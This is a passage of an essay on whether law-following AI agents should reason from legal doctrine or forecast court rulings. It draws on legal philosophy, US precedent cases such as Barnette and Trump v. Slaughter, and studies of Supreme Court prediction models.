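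### Conforming, complying and deferring

The philosopher Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, distinguished between conforming to a reason and complying with it. You conform to a reason if you do what it favours, whatever your motive, and you comply with it if you act for that reason. Someone who stays at home during a curfew because they are tired conforms to the curfew but doesn't comply with it. In a similar example from Hart, a baby happens to move a chess piece in a way the rules allow. An adult might make the same move without thinking about the rules, but would cite them if challenged.

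Raz is also known for the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) describes the idea as prominent in Raz's account of legitimate authority. Suppose a driver is late and thinks that 40 miles an hour would be safe on a road with a limit of 30. If the limit is an exclusionary reason, it adds weight to the case for driving slowly and is also a reason not to act on being late.

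An AI that predicts court outcomes can treat the law as something like a binding reason, and not just as another factor to weigh, if its designers set the level of legal risk it accepts without regard to the principal's profit.

Under Raz's distinction, "following the law" can mean at least three things. Suppose a city bans delivery robots from a park after dark, and an AI agent plans the robots' routes.

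The agent might follow the law only in the sense that its robots stay out of the park at night. This is conformity, and it could be accidental if the robots avoid the park only because the road around it is faster. A predictive agent can conform as long as its forecasts are accurate and the courts apply the ban correctly. People who walk in the park at night may care only about conformity.

If the agent keeps the robots out of the park because of the ban, it is complying with the ban. A predictive agent doesn't do this directly, because it uses the ban only as evidence of how a court would rule. If the ban stayed the same but a new judge always sided with delivery companies, a predictive agent would send its robots through the park, while an agent guided by the ban would still keep them on the road.

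The best defence is that the ban guides a predictive agent indirectly. A patient who takes a medicine only because a doctor prescribed it is still responding to the medical reasons for taking it, through the doctor. Likewise, the ban can guide the judge, and a forecast of the judge's decision can guide the agent. But this works only if the judge is following the ban, which the new judge is not doing.

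**Deference to an authorised interpreter.** The agent might let a court's reading of the ban replace its own. This is the most promising sense for a predictive agent, and Raz's account of authority gives it some support. Roughly, Raz thought an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. An agent that interprets statutes badly might well do better by deferring to judges.

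A court gives directives by deciding cases, after it has heard both sides. If no court has ruled on delivery robots, an AI that predicts rulings has no directive to defer to, only its guess about what one would be. An employee who does what she thinks her manager would want is deferential in an ordinary sense, but if she guesses wrong, she can't say she was following orders. Where courts have ruled, a doctrinal agent also defers to them, because precedent is part of doctrine.

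So a predictive agent can do what the law requires and can defer to courts, though on open questions it defers only to the rulings it expects. The rules themselves guide it only through its predictions of how judges will rule.

### Dworkin and the best justification

Dworkin thought that whether a legal claim is correct depends on the best justification of a community's past legal decisions. To find out what the law is, an interpreter looks for principles that fit the existing statutes and rulings reasonably well. If several sets fit, the interpreter chooses the one that best justifies those decisions morally.

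Suppose courts have held that website terms bind visitors who clicked "I agree" and don't bind visitors who had no fair chance to see them. Both rulings fit the principle that people are bound only by what they have agreed to. They also fit the principle that people are bound by any terms they had a fair chance to read before using the site. The founder's agent has read the terms but hasn't clicked anything, so it is free to copy under the first principle but might not be under the second.

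A follower of Dworkin would ask which principle better justifies the rulings, while a forecaster would ask which one the judges will choose. Someone could answer either question correctly and get the other wrong.

Dissenting judges show the difference between stating the law and predicting a ruling. A justice on the US Supreme Court may know that the vote will be eight to one and still write that the other eight have misunderstood the law. If statements of law were forecasts of the Court's ruling, her dissent would be absurd, because she would be predicting an outcome she knew wouldn't happen.

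In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin attacked what he called the "plain fact" view, on which the law depends only on what legal institutions have decided in the past. He attributed this view to Hart. In *The Grounds of Law* (2016), Duarte d'Almeida argues that the attack succeeds against the view but is wrongly aimed at Hart. The attack relies on a distinction Hart himself pioneered, between normative statements of law, such as "You may not copy this," and factual statements about law, such as "The court will probably rule against you." If Duarte d'Almeida is right, Hart and Dworkin both accepted this distinction, which is the point that matters most for a predictive agent.

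Predictivists can again argue for deferring to courts, and their argument is stronger here because Dworkin's method requires a moral judgment. This is a good reason to prefer forecasts in some disputed cases, but it concerns who should decide, and the forecast still doesn't answer Dworkin's question.

### Moral judgment and machines

Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, brings these debates to computers. Davis imagines a program that predicts legal outcomes better than the best lawyers, and asks whether a company that makes self-driving cars would still need human lawyers. The program is called Hercules, after Dworkin's imaginary judge of superhuman ability. (The name is a little misleading, since Dworkin's Hercules looks for the best justification of past decisions and doesn't forecast anything.)

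Davis's answer depends on why the company wants to know the law. If it is worried about being sued, it only needs a description of the law or a prediction of rulings, which the program could supply. If it thinks it has a moral duty to obey the law, legal sources will often be too indeterminate to guide it, and someone will have to make moral judgments to interpret them. Davis finds it much harder to imagine a computer doing that, and sees this as a possible reason to keep people involved in saying what the law is.

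A law-following agent seems to belong in the second group, because it is meant to obey the law even when there is no risk of a lawsuit. A predictivist can reply that if humans should make the moral judgments in law, an agent that forecasts human judges stays closer to that ideal than a doctrinal agent that makes the judgments itself. But in most cases no human judge will ever consider the question, which weakens this reply.

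### Afrouzi's syntax monster

Afrouzi's argument in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) doesn't depend on whether law involves morality. Afrouzi grants that a machine might predict judges perfectly. In one thought experiment, a Martian physicist tracks every particle in the universe and can work out each word a judge would write. In another, a "syntax monster" predicts those words from statistical patterns in earlier texts. People then let these creatures replace their judges.

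Suppose one of them rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only describe an arrangement of particles that would have led a human judge to print those words. The syntax monster can only describe patterns in other documents. Neither answer gives Tom a reason he ought to pay, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave.

The standard is very low. The reason doesn't have to be a good one, and "there is a rule that says so" would be enough. Afrouzi claims that AI systems can't meet even this standard, because they only predict, from correlations, what humans would regard as correct.

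The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that AI judges would be acceptable if they could write persuasive legal arguments for their decisions. Afrouzi replies that an argument added after a decision is not the basis for that decision. We accept a court's ruling partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons, which matters especially when several outcomes would be defensible. Juries are the hardest case for this reply because they give no reasons. Afrouzi calls the jury objection powerful and sketches several answers without fully defending any.

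This argument has less force against an agent that only has to obey the law. Afrouzi accepts that the syntax monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects a market forecast to justify anything. An agent that forecasts a ruling to decide whether its principal may copy a website is much more like the economist than the judge, because it isn't ordering anyone to pay. The argument has more force against the agent that decides benefit claims, whose decisions bind other people.

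The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes between text-driven and data-driven law, a distinction Afrouzi compares to this argument. If an official refuses the benefit claim because of the wording of a regulation, the claimant can argue that the official misread it. That argument would be harder to make if the refusal rested on a pattern in past rulings, though the claimant could still say that the pattern is inaccurate.

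Afrouzi also describes a content moderation experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues that gives predictivists some support. People were more likely to say that a post contained hate speech than that it broke a rule against hate speech. A system trained on the first kind of answer therefore flagged posts that human moderators would have left up. A doctrinal agent that only checked whether an act had some forbidden feature could be too strict in the same way, while an agent that forecast human judgments would allow for their leniency. A better doctrinal agent would look for the unstated exceptions that people apply, but it would have to know that they exist.

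The larger problem with using Afrouzi's argument to support doctrine is that it applies to every AI system that works by correlation. On this view, a language model that reads a statute, compares precedents and writes out a conclusion would only be predicting what legal reasoning looks like. If that is right, nobody can build a true doctrinal agent with current methods, and the choice is between a system that predicts court outcomes and one that predicts legal reasoning.

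The argument against machine judges may not be right. Afrouzi accepts that human judges reason even though their brains run on physical processes that contain no legal reasons, because the reasoning takes place at a higher level. A language model's written argument may relate to its statistics in roughly the way a judge's argument relates to the judge's neurons. Afrouzi rejects this comparison because, on his view, an algorithm reduces to the activity of its circuits in a way that conscious thought doesn't reduce to brain activity. That claim is disputed in the philosophy of mind, and much of the argument against machine judges depends on it.

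## The middle position: predicting courts only on legal grounds

An agent could forecast court decisions using only what a court may properly take into account, such as statutes, precedents and the arguments each side could make, and leave out other information that would make its forecasts more accurate. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a limit like this for law-following agents, based on a kind of forecast that US federal courts have been making since the 1930s.

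### What the agent may not count on

O'Keefe and colleagues value forecasts of court rulings partly because they protect against strange readings of the law. Some Americans, for example, sincerely argue that the states never properly ratified the Sixteenth Amendment, which allows a federal income tax. A payroll agent that found this convincing would stop withholding the tax from everyone's wages. If it forecast court rulings instead, it would keep withholding, because courts have consistently rejected the argument.

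An agent with no limits on its forecasts, however, could make an act "lawful" by planning to corrupt the court. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore forbid it to count on bribes, perjury, a pardon, intimidation of judges or jurors, or illegally hidden evidence. These could change the outcome, but they don't seem to bear on whether the conduct was legal.

An agent that predicts only whether a court would find a violation needs a rule excluding bribery and hidden evidence from its predictions, because they change the court's finding. It doesn't need a rule for pardons, because a pardon spares the offender without any court deciding that the act was legal, so it doesn't affect the prediction.

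A principal can also win lawfully for reasons unrelated to the merits of a case, by outspending the other side or suing in a district with a sympathetic judge. To remove the effect of unequal spending, the prediction rule has the agent assume that both sides argue the case fully. Designers can address the choice of judge by fixing which court's decisions the agent predicts before anyone knows which court would suit the principal.

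### The Erie guess

Federal courts in the United States often hear disputes between citizens of different states. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to decide the substance of these disputes by state law, including the law state judges have made. Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law. If that court hasn't settled a question, the federal court predicts how it would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an Erie guess. The aim is for a party to get the same result in federal court as in the local state court.

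In *Mason v. American Emery Wheel Works* (1957), a federal appeals court in Boston had to apply the law of Mississippi, where an emery wheel had broken and injured a man at work. Under a 1928 Mississippi decision, a manufacturer owed no duty of care to people who hadn't bought from it directly. Most other states had since dropped that rule, and Mississippi's highest court had spoken well of the change in a case that didn't require it to decide the point. The appeals court predicted that Mississippi would drop the rule too, and let the claim go ahead.

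The appeals court relied only on legal sources. Federal judges making an Erie guess also look at decisions by the state's lower appeals courts and at legal treatises. In most states, judges who are too unsure can put the question directly to the state's highest court.

O'Keefe and colleagues cite Connor Clerkin's *Predicated Predictions* (2021), a study of how federal judges predict changes in state law. They also quote an example from the Harvard law professor Stephen Sachs, in which a federal judge predicts that a state supreme court will rule a certain way because its swing justice, whose vote decides close cases, "is easily bribed". The prediction might be accurate, but no federal judge could defend it, because a bribe is not a reason under state law.

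Sachs's example goes beyond the list of things the agent may not plan to do, because the federal judge is only using a true fact about the court, not offering a bribe. An agent bound by the same standard would have to ignore corruption it had no part in.

### Precedents that only the Supreme Court may overrule

In *Mason*, a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent, but federal courts are not allowed to do the same with US Supreme Court precedents.

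The Supreme Court made this clear in *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989). A federal appeals court had declined to follow a 1953 precedent about arbitration between investors and brokers because later decisions had undermined it. The Supreme Court agreed that the precedent was wrong and overruled it, but said the appeals court should have followed the precedent and left the overruling to the Supreme Court.

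*Agostini v. Felton* (1997) is an even clearer case. In 1985 the Supreme Court had barred New York from sending public-school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. By 1994, five of the nine justices had said that the Court should reconsider or overrule that decision. New York's school authorities then asked a trial court to lift the ban, and it refused. The trial court had very strong evidence that the Supreme Court would overrule the 1985 decision, and the Supreme Court did so by five votes to four. But it also said that the trial court had been right to refuse.

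The instruction helps keep constitutional rights the same across the 94 federal trial courts. If each court followed its own forecast, people in Boston might have a constitutional right that people in Baltimore lacked, even though the Supreme Court had not changed the law.

An agent could copy this division of labour by following a precedent where one directly applies and forecasting the court's decision on legal grounds where the question is open. In two famous cases, the outcome depended almost entirely on whether to follow the precedent or the forecast.

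### The flag salute cases

The first dispute began in 1935 with Lillian Gobitas, a seventh-grader in Pennsylvania. As the Federal Judicial Center's *The Flag Salute Cases* recounts, she was a Jehovah's Witness and believed she should not salute the flag at school. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Supreme Court allowed schools to require the salute. West Virginia then made it mandatory in its public schools, which repeatedly sent home the children of another Witness family, the Barnetts, for refusing.

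The Barnetts sued. A three-judge panel heard the case, and the Supreme Court would have to hear any appeal from its decision, according to the Federal Judicial Center. *Gobitis* had been decided only two years earlier and seemed to settle the matter.

In *Barnette v. West Virginia State Board of Education* (1942), Judge John Parker wrote that the panel would ordinarily follow a Supreme Court decision whether it agreed with it or not. But four of the seven justices still on the Court from *Gobitis* had publicly said that the decision was unsound. One had dissented in *Gobitis* itself, and the other three had changed their minds in a later case. The panel declined to follow *Gobitis* and ruled for the families.

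Four votes are not a majority of nine. If the four kept to their view and the other three stood by *Gobitis*, the families needed at least one vote from the two remaining seats. With even odds on each, independently, the chance of getting one was

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The count was only a small part of Parker's opinion. In most of it, he argued that the state could override a religious scruple only to prevent a clear and present danger, and that a few children who didn't salute posed none. Parker used the forecast to set *Gobitis* aside, and then decided the case by legal argument. He also wrote that court decisions are evidence of the law and not the law itself, which is nearly the opposite of Holmes's view.

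On 14 June 1943, the Supreme Court overruled *Gobitis* by six votes to three in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*. The four critics voted as Parker expected, both newer justices joined them, and the other three stood by the old decision.

### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer law. Its founding statute allows the president to remove any of its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these faults, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

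There were already reasons to doubt that *Humphrey's Executor* would last. In 2010 and 2020, the Supreme Court had refused to extend it to new situations. In May 2025, while Slaughter's lawsuit was under way, the Court let the president keep members of two other agencies out of office until their cases ended.

Loren AliKhan, a trial judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ordered Slaughter's reinstatement on 17 July. The government asked for a stay, which would suspend the order during the appeal. A court deciding whether to grant a stay has to consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, so US law requires a forecast here too. The government relied on the Supreme Court's May order. AliKhan answered in *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025) that the May order had mentioned neither the FTC nor *Humphrey's Executor*, and she refused to "presume that a ninety-year-old ruling is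 no longer good law".

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed by two votes to one in *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025). The majority wrote that the government had no prospect of winning because the case concerned the same agency and the same statute as *Humphrey's Executor*. The prediction was easy because the majority asked how an appeals court bound by existing precedent would have to rule, rather than how the Supreme Court would rule.

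Judge Neomi Rao dissented. She had long thought *Humphrey's Executor* was wrong but agreed that only the Supreme Court could overrule it. She would have granted the stay on other grounds, including doubts about whether a court could reinstate an official the president had removed.

The Supreme Court granted the stay on 22 September and took over the case. Justice Elena Kagan objected in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) that "until the deed is done, *Humphrey's* controls". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that the restriction violated the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

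### What each agent would have advised

In one hypothetical case, an agent working for a West Virginia school in September 1942 gets an order to expel a child who won't salute the flag. In another, an agent managing the FTC's computer accounts in March 2025 gets an order to lock Slaughter out.

| | Expelling the child | Locking Slaughter out |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctrinal agent** | Lawful, because *Gobitis* applies | Unlawful, because *Humphrey's Executor* applies |
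| **Predictive agent that forecasts the trial court** | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful |
| **Predictive agent that forecasts the Supreme Court** | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
| **How the trial court ruled** | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| **How the Supreme Court ruled** | Unlawful | Lawful |

The predictive agent's advice depends on which court's ruling it forecasts. In the flag case, an agent that forecast the trial court's ruling would probably have been wrong, since few people would have expected Parker's panel to depart from a recent Supreme Court decision.

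The forecasting agent's decision also depends on how much legal risk its designers allow. If the FTC's agent estimated a 25% chance that the Supreme Court would find the dismissal unlawful, it would lock Slaughter out if it was allowed to accept a risk of up to 50%. With a limit of 10%, it would refuse, as the doctrinal agent would. At that limit, the two would disagree only if the forecaster put the chance that the Court would overrule *Humphrey's Executor* above 90%.

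It is less clear whether the doctrinal agent was mistaken about Slaughter. The Supreme Court based its 2026 ruling on the Constitution's text and early history, which implies that the restriction had been invalid since Congress created it in 1914. On that view, the dismissal was lawful from the start and the forecaster was right. But the Court also expects lower courts to apply its precedents until it overrules them, and in 2025 an agent could only have guessed at the 2026 ruling.

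The September 2025 stay complicated the doctrinal agent's position because it let the dismissal take effect temporarily without overruling any precedent. The agent could then have closed Slaughter's accounts while still holding that the president had no right to dismiss her under existing precedent.

### How much an emergency order reveals

*The Foreshadow Docket*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that Supreme Court emergency orders that hint at a change in the law are not binding precedent for lower courts, because they rest on the justices' own guess about a later decision, which can be wrong. For example, the Court suspended a lower court's order against Alabama's electoral map in 2022, but decided in 2023, after full argument, that the lower court had been right.

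Emergency orders also give little indication of how confident the justices are, because a court may need only a "fair prospect" that one side will win to grant a stay. A later court that needs more confidence can't rely on the earlier prediction alone. In July 2025, in another case about a dismissal, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that there was a fair prospect, though not a certainty, that the Court would narrow or overrule its precedent.

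Courts haven't put a number on "fair prospect", but suppose it means a 40% chance. An agent with a 10% threshold must be at least 90% sure that an act is lawful. Even if it accepted the justices' guess, the emergency order alone would leave it far short of that.

Scholars disagree about whether lower courts should pay attention to such signals. *The Foreshadow Docket* quotes the legal theorist Lawrence Solum, who says that predictions of what the Supreme Court will do are not law and that judges shouldn't base decisions on them. Richard Re, by contrast, proposes that lower courts could follow signals from a majority of the justices, as long as the result is reasonably consistent with existing precedent. Re's approach would help an agent resolve an ambiguity, but wouldn't have let it treat *Humphrey's Executor* as no longer good law.

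### Whether an agent should follow the rule for lower courts

The Supreme Court told lower courts not to anticipate its rulings, but an AI agent isn't a court. A lawyer may tell a client that a precedent will probably be overruled, and the client may decide to take the risk. The Court got the chance to overrule *Gobitis* only because children refused to salute the flag, and *Humphrey's Executor* only because a president ignored it.

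In the 1990s, two law professors set out the basic disagreement about whether lower courts should predict how higher courts would rule. In *Precedent and Prediction* (1994), Evan Caminker compared two models of a lower court's job. Judges could either reach their own view of the law within the limits of precedent, or act as proxies for the higher court and try to decide as it would. Caminker thought the proxy model more defensible than most lawyers assumed, partly because it can spare the parties an appeal. Michael Dorf objected in *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995) that such forecasts make the law depend on who the judges are, which the rule of law is supposed to prevent.

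*The Foreshadow Docket* discusses more recent versions of both positions. Dworkin compared judges to authors who take turns writing a novel, each fitting a chapter to the earlier ones. Nina Varsava adds that each author should consider later chapters too. If a later author is sure to redeem Scrooge, an earlier one might hint at it. She also thinks lower courts treat litigants more fairly when they follow the decisions they expect from a higher court, because similar cases then end alike.

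Richard Fallon replies, in effect, that judges don't all have the same powers. Supreme Court justices who think a precedent is wrong may keep it or overrule it, while lower-court judges must follow it. In Hart's terms, different officials have different rules of recognition. Designers would have to decide which rule of recognition an AI agent should have.

There is a good case for giving an AI agent the lower courts' rule. If a judge wrongly anticipates what the Supreme Court will do, the losing side can appeal, and in *Barnette* the Court had to hear the appeal. An agent's wrong guess may never come to light. The danger is greatest inside government. If every federal agency had relied on agents that forecast the Supreme Court, the president could have gained control of the independent agencies as soon as the agents predicted that the Court would allow it, without waiting for a ruling.

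But following a bad precedent also does harm. If Parker's panel had applied *Gobitis*, the state could have kept the Barnett children out of school for eight more months, until the Supreme Court ruled.

A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?*, suggests a way to combine the two models. A judge might have one duty to get the law right and another to avoid wasting people's money on decisions that a higher court will reverse. Prediction would then limit what a judge may decide, but it would not be a source of law.

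An agent could work in a similar way, refusing an act if a binding precedent prohibits it or if the agent predicts, on legal grounds, that a court would rule against it. It would then have refused both to expel the child and to lock Slaughter out. But such an agent would refuse more often, and refusing isn't always neutral. By leaving Slaughter's accounts open, it would have helped an official keep exercising power after a dismissal that the Supreme Court later upheld.

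Avery (2022), in *Predicting, Up and Down*, surveyed nearly 200 sitting US judges about legal prediction and argued that scholars had missed a distinction between two tasks. "Predicting up" means forecasting what a later decision-maker will do, as Parker did. "Predicting down" means forecasting what the person a decision is about will do, such as whether a defendant will appear for trial. A law-following agent that forecasts courts is predicting up. Avery lists "technological-legal lock-in" among the risks. This could easily happen with agents, because if they all act on forecasts drawn from past rulings, fewer disputes will reach the courts that could change those rulings.

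### Whether the filtered forecast is just doctrine

Designers could keep improper grounds out of a forecast in two ways. They could show the agent only legal materials and have it forecast what the real court will do. Or they could have it forecast what the court would do if it decided honestly, on legal grounds alone.

Hiding the improper grounds doesn't work well. Suppose that honest judges in some city would find a certain kind of eviction unlawful in 60% of cases. Landlords bribe the judge in 20% of cases, however, and bribed judges always let the eviction stand. The share of cases in which the court finds a violation is

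0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48.

An agent that has learned from past results will forecast 48%, even if it has never heard of the bribes. With a threshold of 50%, it will carry out an eviction that it would have refused if the judges had been honest.

So designers have to ask the agent how a court would rule if it decided only on legal grounds. To predict that, the agent has to work out what the statutes and precedents support, which requires much the same reasoning a doctrinal agent uses. It also needs doctrine to tell whether a precedent directly applies. In Slaughter's case, the government argued that the FTC's powers had grown beyond those considered in *Humphrey's Executor*, partly because the agency could now seek financial penalties in court. The D.C. Circuit used ordinary legal reasoning to answer this argument, comparing the agency's powers in 1935 with its powers today.

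The filtered forecast still differs from doctrinal reasoning in that the agent reasons from the court's point of view instead of its own. In a similar example from Raz, a meat-eater can correctly tell a vegetarian friend "you shouldn't eat that" without being a vegetarian. An agent that finds a statute's purpose more persuasive than its wording can likewise work out what a textualist court would decide. The payroll agent can find the argument about the Sixteenth Amendment persuasive and still withhold tax. The filtered forecast therefore keeps the protection against strange readings that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted.

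However, forecasts of an honest court are harder to score. In the city with the bribes, an agent that correctly predicted that honest judges would find violations 60% of the time would look badly calibrated, because the real courts found them only 48% of the time. Where corruption is rare, the scores would still be a reasonable measure of the agent's accuracy.

Explanations could help fill this gap. According to the workshop report from Lawfare, people need to know the reasons for an agent's decision to contest it or settle who is liable. One technique the report describes is the argument graph, a diagram that connects each step of a legal argument to the conclusion. Researchers have drawn such graphs for US trade secret law, the ownership of wild animals, and the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights.

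If an agent attached a graph of its argument to each forecast, a reviewer could check that every step rested on a legal ground. The reviewer would notice, for example, a step that relied on the judge's brother owning the building. But the graph shows only the argument the agent offers, which may not be what produced the forecast. The judicial opinions the agent learns from have the same problem, because judges often deliberately leave out parts of their reasoning.

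### Ideology and voting records

Bribery is an easy case because everyone agrees it is improper. A judge's politics are a harder case because they can help predict votes and often overlap with the judge's legal views.

Under one possible test, a ground is legal if a lawyer could offer it to the judge as a reason for deciding the case. A lawyer could say "Your Honour held in an earlier case that this clause covers software", but not "Your Honour usually sides with employers", even if that is accurate. The name of the president who appointed the judge also fails the test.

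By this test, a judge's published legal views are proper grounds on an open question, as when the court in *Mason* relied on approving remarks in a Mississippi opinion. Such views are not enough to set aside a Supreme Court precedent, since in *Agostini* even the published views of five justices had not changed the law. Parker set aside a precedent on that basis, but a lower court today could not.

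A judge's voting record can reflect a legal view or a political preference. If a judge has read tax exemptions narrowly in ten cases and explained why each time, that is evidence of a legal view. Favouring the government in tax, immigration and criminal cases alike, with a different reason each time, looks more like a political preference. Both patterns are useful for predicting votes with a statistical model, so the designers, or the agent itself, would have to tell them apart.

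The Volokh Conspiracy post makes a similar distinction. It is more open to lower courts following the general direction of recent Supreme Court rulings than to their applying precedents differently because a new justice has joined the Court. For example, when Samuel Alito replaced Sandra Day O'Connor in 2006, many precedents decided 5–4 suddenly looked weak, although the change in membership added no legal argument against them.

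In most courts, the agent's own ignorance does much of the filtering. Federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges, chosen more or less at random. Suppose that half of the possible panels would find a violation with a probability of 85%, and the other half with a probability of 35%. Before anyone has sued, the agent can only average them:

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60.

With a threshold of 50%, the AI refrains. If it knew which panel would hear the case and used that knowledge, the same act would be lawful before one set of judges and unlawful before another, which is what Dorf objected to.

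The Supreme Court is different because the same nine justices hear almost every case and everybody knows who they are. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the six justices in the majority were all appointed by Republican presidents and the three dissenters were all appointed by Democrats. An agent that knew only this might have predicted the result correctly, but so might an agent that ignored party and read the Court's decisions since 2010. A ban on using ideology would therefore have reduced accuracy little in that case. It could reduce accuracy much more in cases where the legal sources are less clear.

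## How well US Supreme Court decisions can be forecast, and from what

The US Supreme Court suits forecasting experiments because it decides a known list of cases each term and publishes how every justice voted. A term begins in October and takes its name from that year, so the 2024 term ended in the summer of 2025. Researchers usually predict only whether the Court will affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

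The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear and seldom takes one it thinks was decided correctly, so these days it reverses much more often than it affirms. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, counted 41 reversals among 56 cases in the 2024 term. Someone who knew nothing about those cases could have got 73% of them right by always answering "reverse", so a forecaster's accuracy means little unless it exceeds that figure.

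### Six facts about a case

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts for the 2002 term with those of legal experts, and the model did better. The same four scholars explain how the model worked in a shorter article, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

The model learned from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six facts about each case: the regional appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party asking for a reversal, the type of party on the other side, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether anyone had argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. It used no statutes, precedents or legal arguments.

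A computer used these facts to build classification trees, which are flow charts of questions chosen because they best separated past votes to affirm from past votes to reverse. Two trees checked whether a case looked like a unanimous liberal or a unanimous conservative decision. If they didn't settle the matter, a separate tree for each justice forecast that justice's vote. The first question in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court's decision was liberal. If it was, the tree forecast that she would vote to reverse.

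Such a tree can miss a difference that matters to the justice, as it did for O'Connor in two cases from that term, *Grutter v. Bollinger* and *Gratz v. Bollinger*. Both concerned the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan. The six facts the model used were the same in both cases, so it forecast that she would vote to reverse in each. She voted to uphold the law school's policy, which assessed applicants individually, and to strike down the undergraduate policy, which gave minority applicants automatic points.

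The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each expert predicted cases in their own field and could use any information they liked. Both the experts and the model made their predictions before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyer.

The model forecast 75% of case outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for the experts' individual forecasts. For the votes of individual justices, the model was right 67% of the time and the experts 68%. The experts did worse on case outcomes largely because they were least accurate at forecasting O'Connor, whose vote often decided close cases.

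Experts forecast better as a group than individually. In the study by Martin and colleagues, the experts' majority view was right in 66% of cases, excluding seven in which they were evenly split. If the experts had done as well as usual on those seven, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between their pooled forecasts and the model's about a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the model was better than a panel of experts, but much better evidence that a model using six crude facts can match such a panel.

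The experts did clearly better on narrow questions about the powers of courts. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the Court had to decide whether the wording of a statute prevented a company from moving a worker's lawsuit from state court to federal court. The model forecast a 5–4 reversal, but all three experts correctly forecast that the Court would affirm unanimously.

### Two centuries of votes

The 2002 model could predict votes only for the nine justices it was trained on. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model designed to keep working as the Court's membership changes, and tests it on about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015.

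They took their inputs from a database in which scholars have recorded the parties, legal issue and lower court for every case. They added facts about each justice's record, such as how often the justice had voted to reverse, how often they had dissented, and how far the lower court's decision was from the justice's usual position on the left-right spectrum.

The model was a random forest, a large collection of classification trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of past votes and uses only some of the available facts, so the trees make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the forest averages their forecasts. Suppose a conservative justice is reviewing a liberal decision in favour of a trade union. One tree might rely mainly on the justice's past votes and forecast a vote to reverse. Another might rely on which appeals court made the decision and forecast a vote to affirm.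 If 80 of 125 trees forecast a vote to reverse, so does the forest, with a score of 64%.

The forest's forecast does not depend on what either side argued, so it would stay the same if the union's lawyers replaced their best argument with nonsense.

For each term, the forest was trained only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes. Always predicting "reverse" would have been right in only about 40% of cases over the same two centuries. Katz and colleagues therefore also used a tougher rule, predicting whichever outcome had been more common over the previous ten terms. That rule was right in 67.5% of cases, so the forest's hundreds of inputs added less than three percentage points. Reversal has been the usual outcome in recent decades, and the forest's accuracy fell relative to the "always reverse" rule after John Roberts became chief justice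 in 2005.

Some of the random forest's accuracy came from information that appears late in a case, such as the time since oral argument, which helps because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. A forecaster can use this information for a pending case, but an AI agent deciding whether to do something doesn't have it, because nobody has sued yet.

In an earlier study, summarised in *DRAssist* (2025), Guimerà and Sales-Pardo ignored the content of each case and inferred each justice's vote from the other eight votes in that case and from how all nine had voted before. They got 83% of votes right. This shows how closely the justices' votes are related, but it isn't forecasting, because nobody knows the other eight votes in advance.

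### A language model that uses the briefs

Stiglitz's model is the most accurate of those tested on the 2024 term and the first of them to use the legal arguments in any detail. It is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download and train further. Stiglitz trained it on about 1,000 cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms.

Stiglitz took the information about each case from the lower court's decision, the briefs (the written arguments of the parties and of interested outsiders) and the transcript of the oral argument. Other language models turned these documents into a structured summary that covered, among other things, the consequences of adopting one legal rule over another, and how often and how critically each justice questioned each side. Stiglitz left out press commentary and the date of the decision.

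The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A computer then simulates the vote 10,000 times, accounting for how justices tend to vote together. The share of simulations with a majority for reversal is the forecast probability that the Court will reverse.

Stiglitz also adapted the two older methods to the present Court and ran them on the same term.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
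|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| Human crowd | 76% | about 80% |
| Method of Katz and colleagues | 75% | 68% |
| Method of Ruger and colleagues | 72% | 68% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |

Both older methods were within two percentage points of the "always reverse" rule's accuracy in predicting case outcomes. When Stiglitz limited the random forest to facts available at oral argument, it was 73% accurate, the same as the rule.

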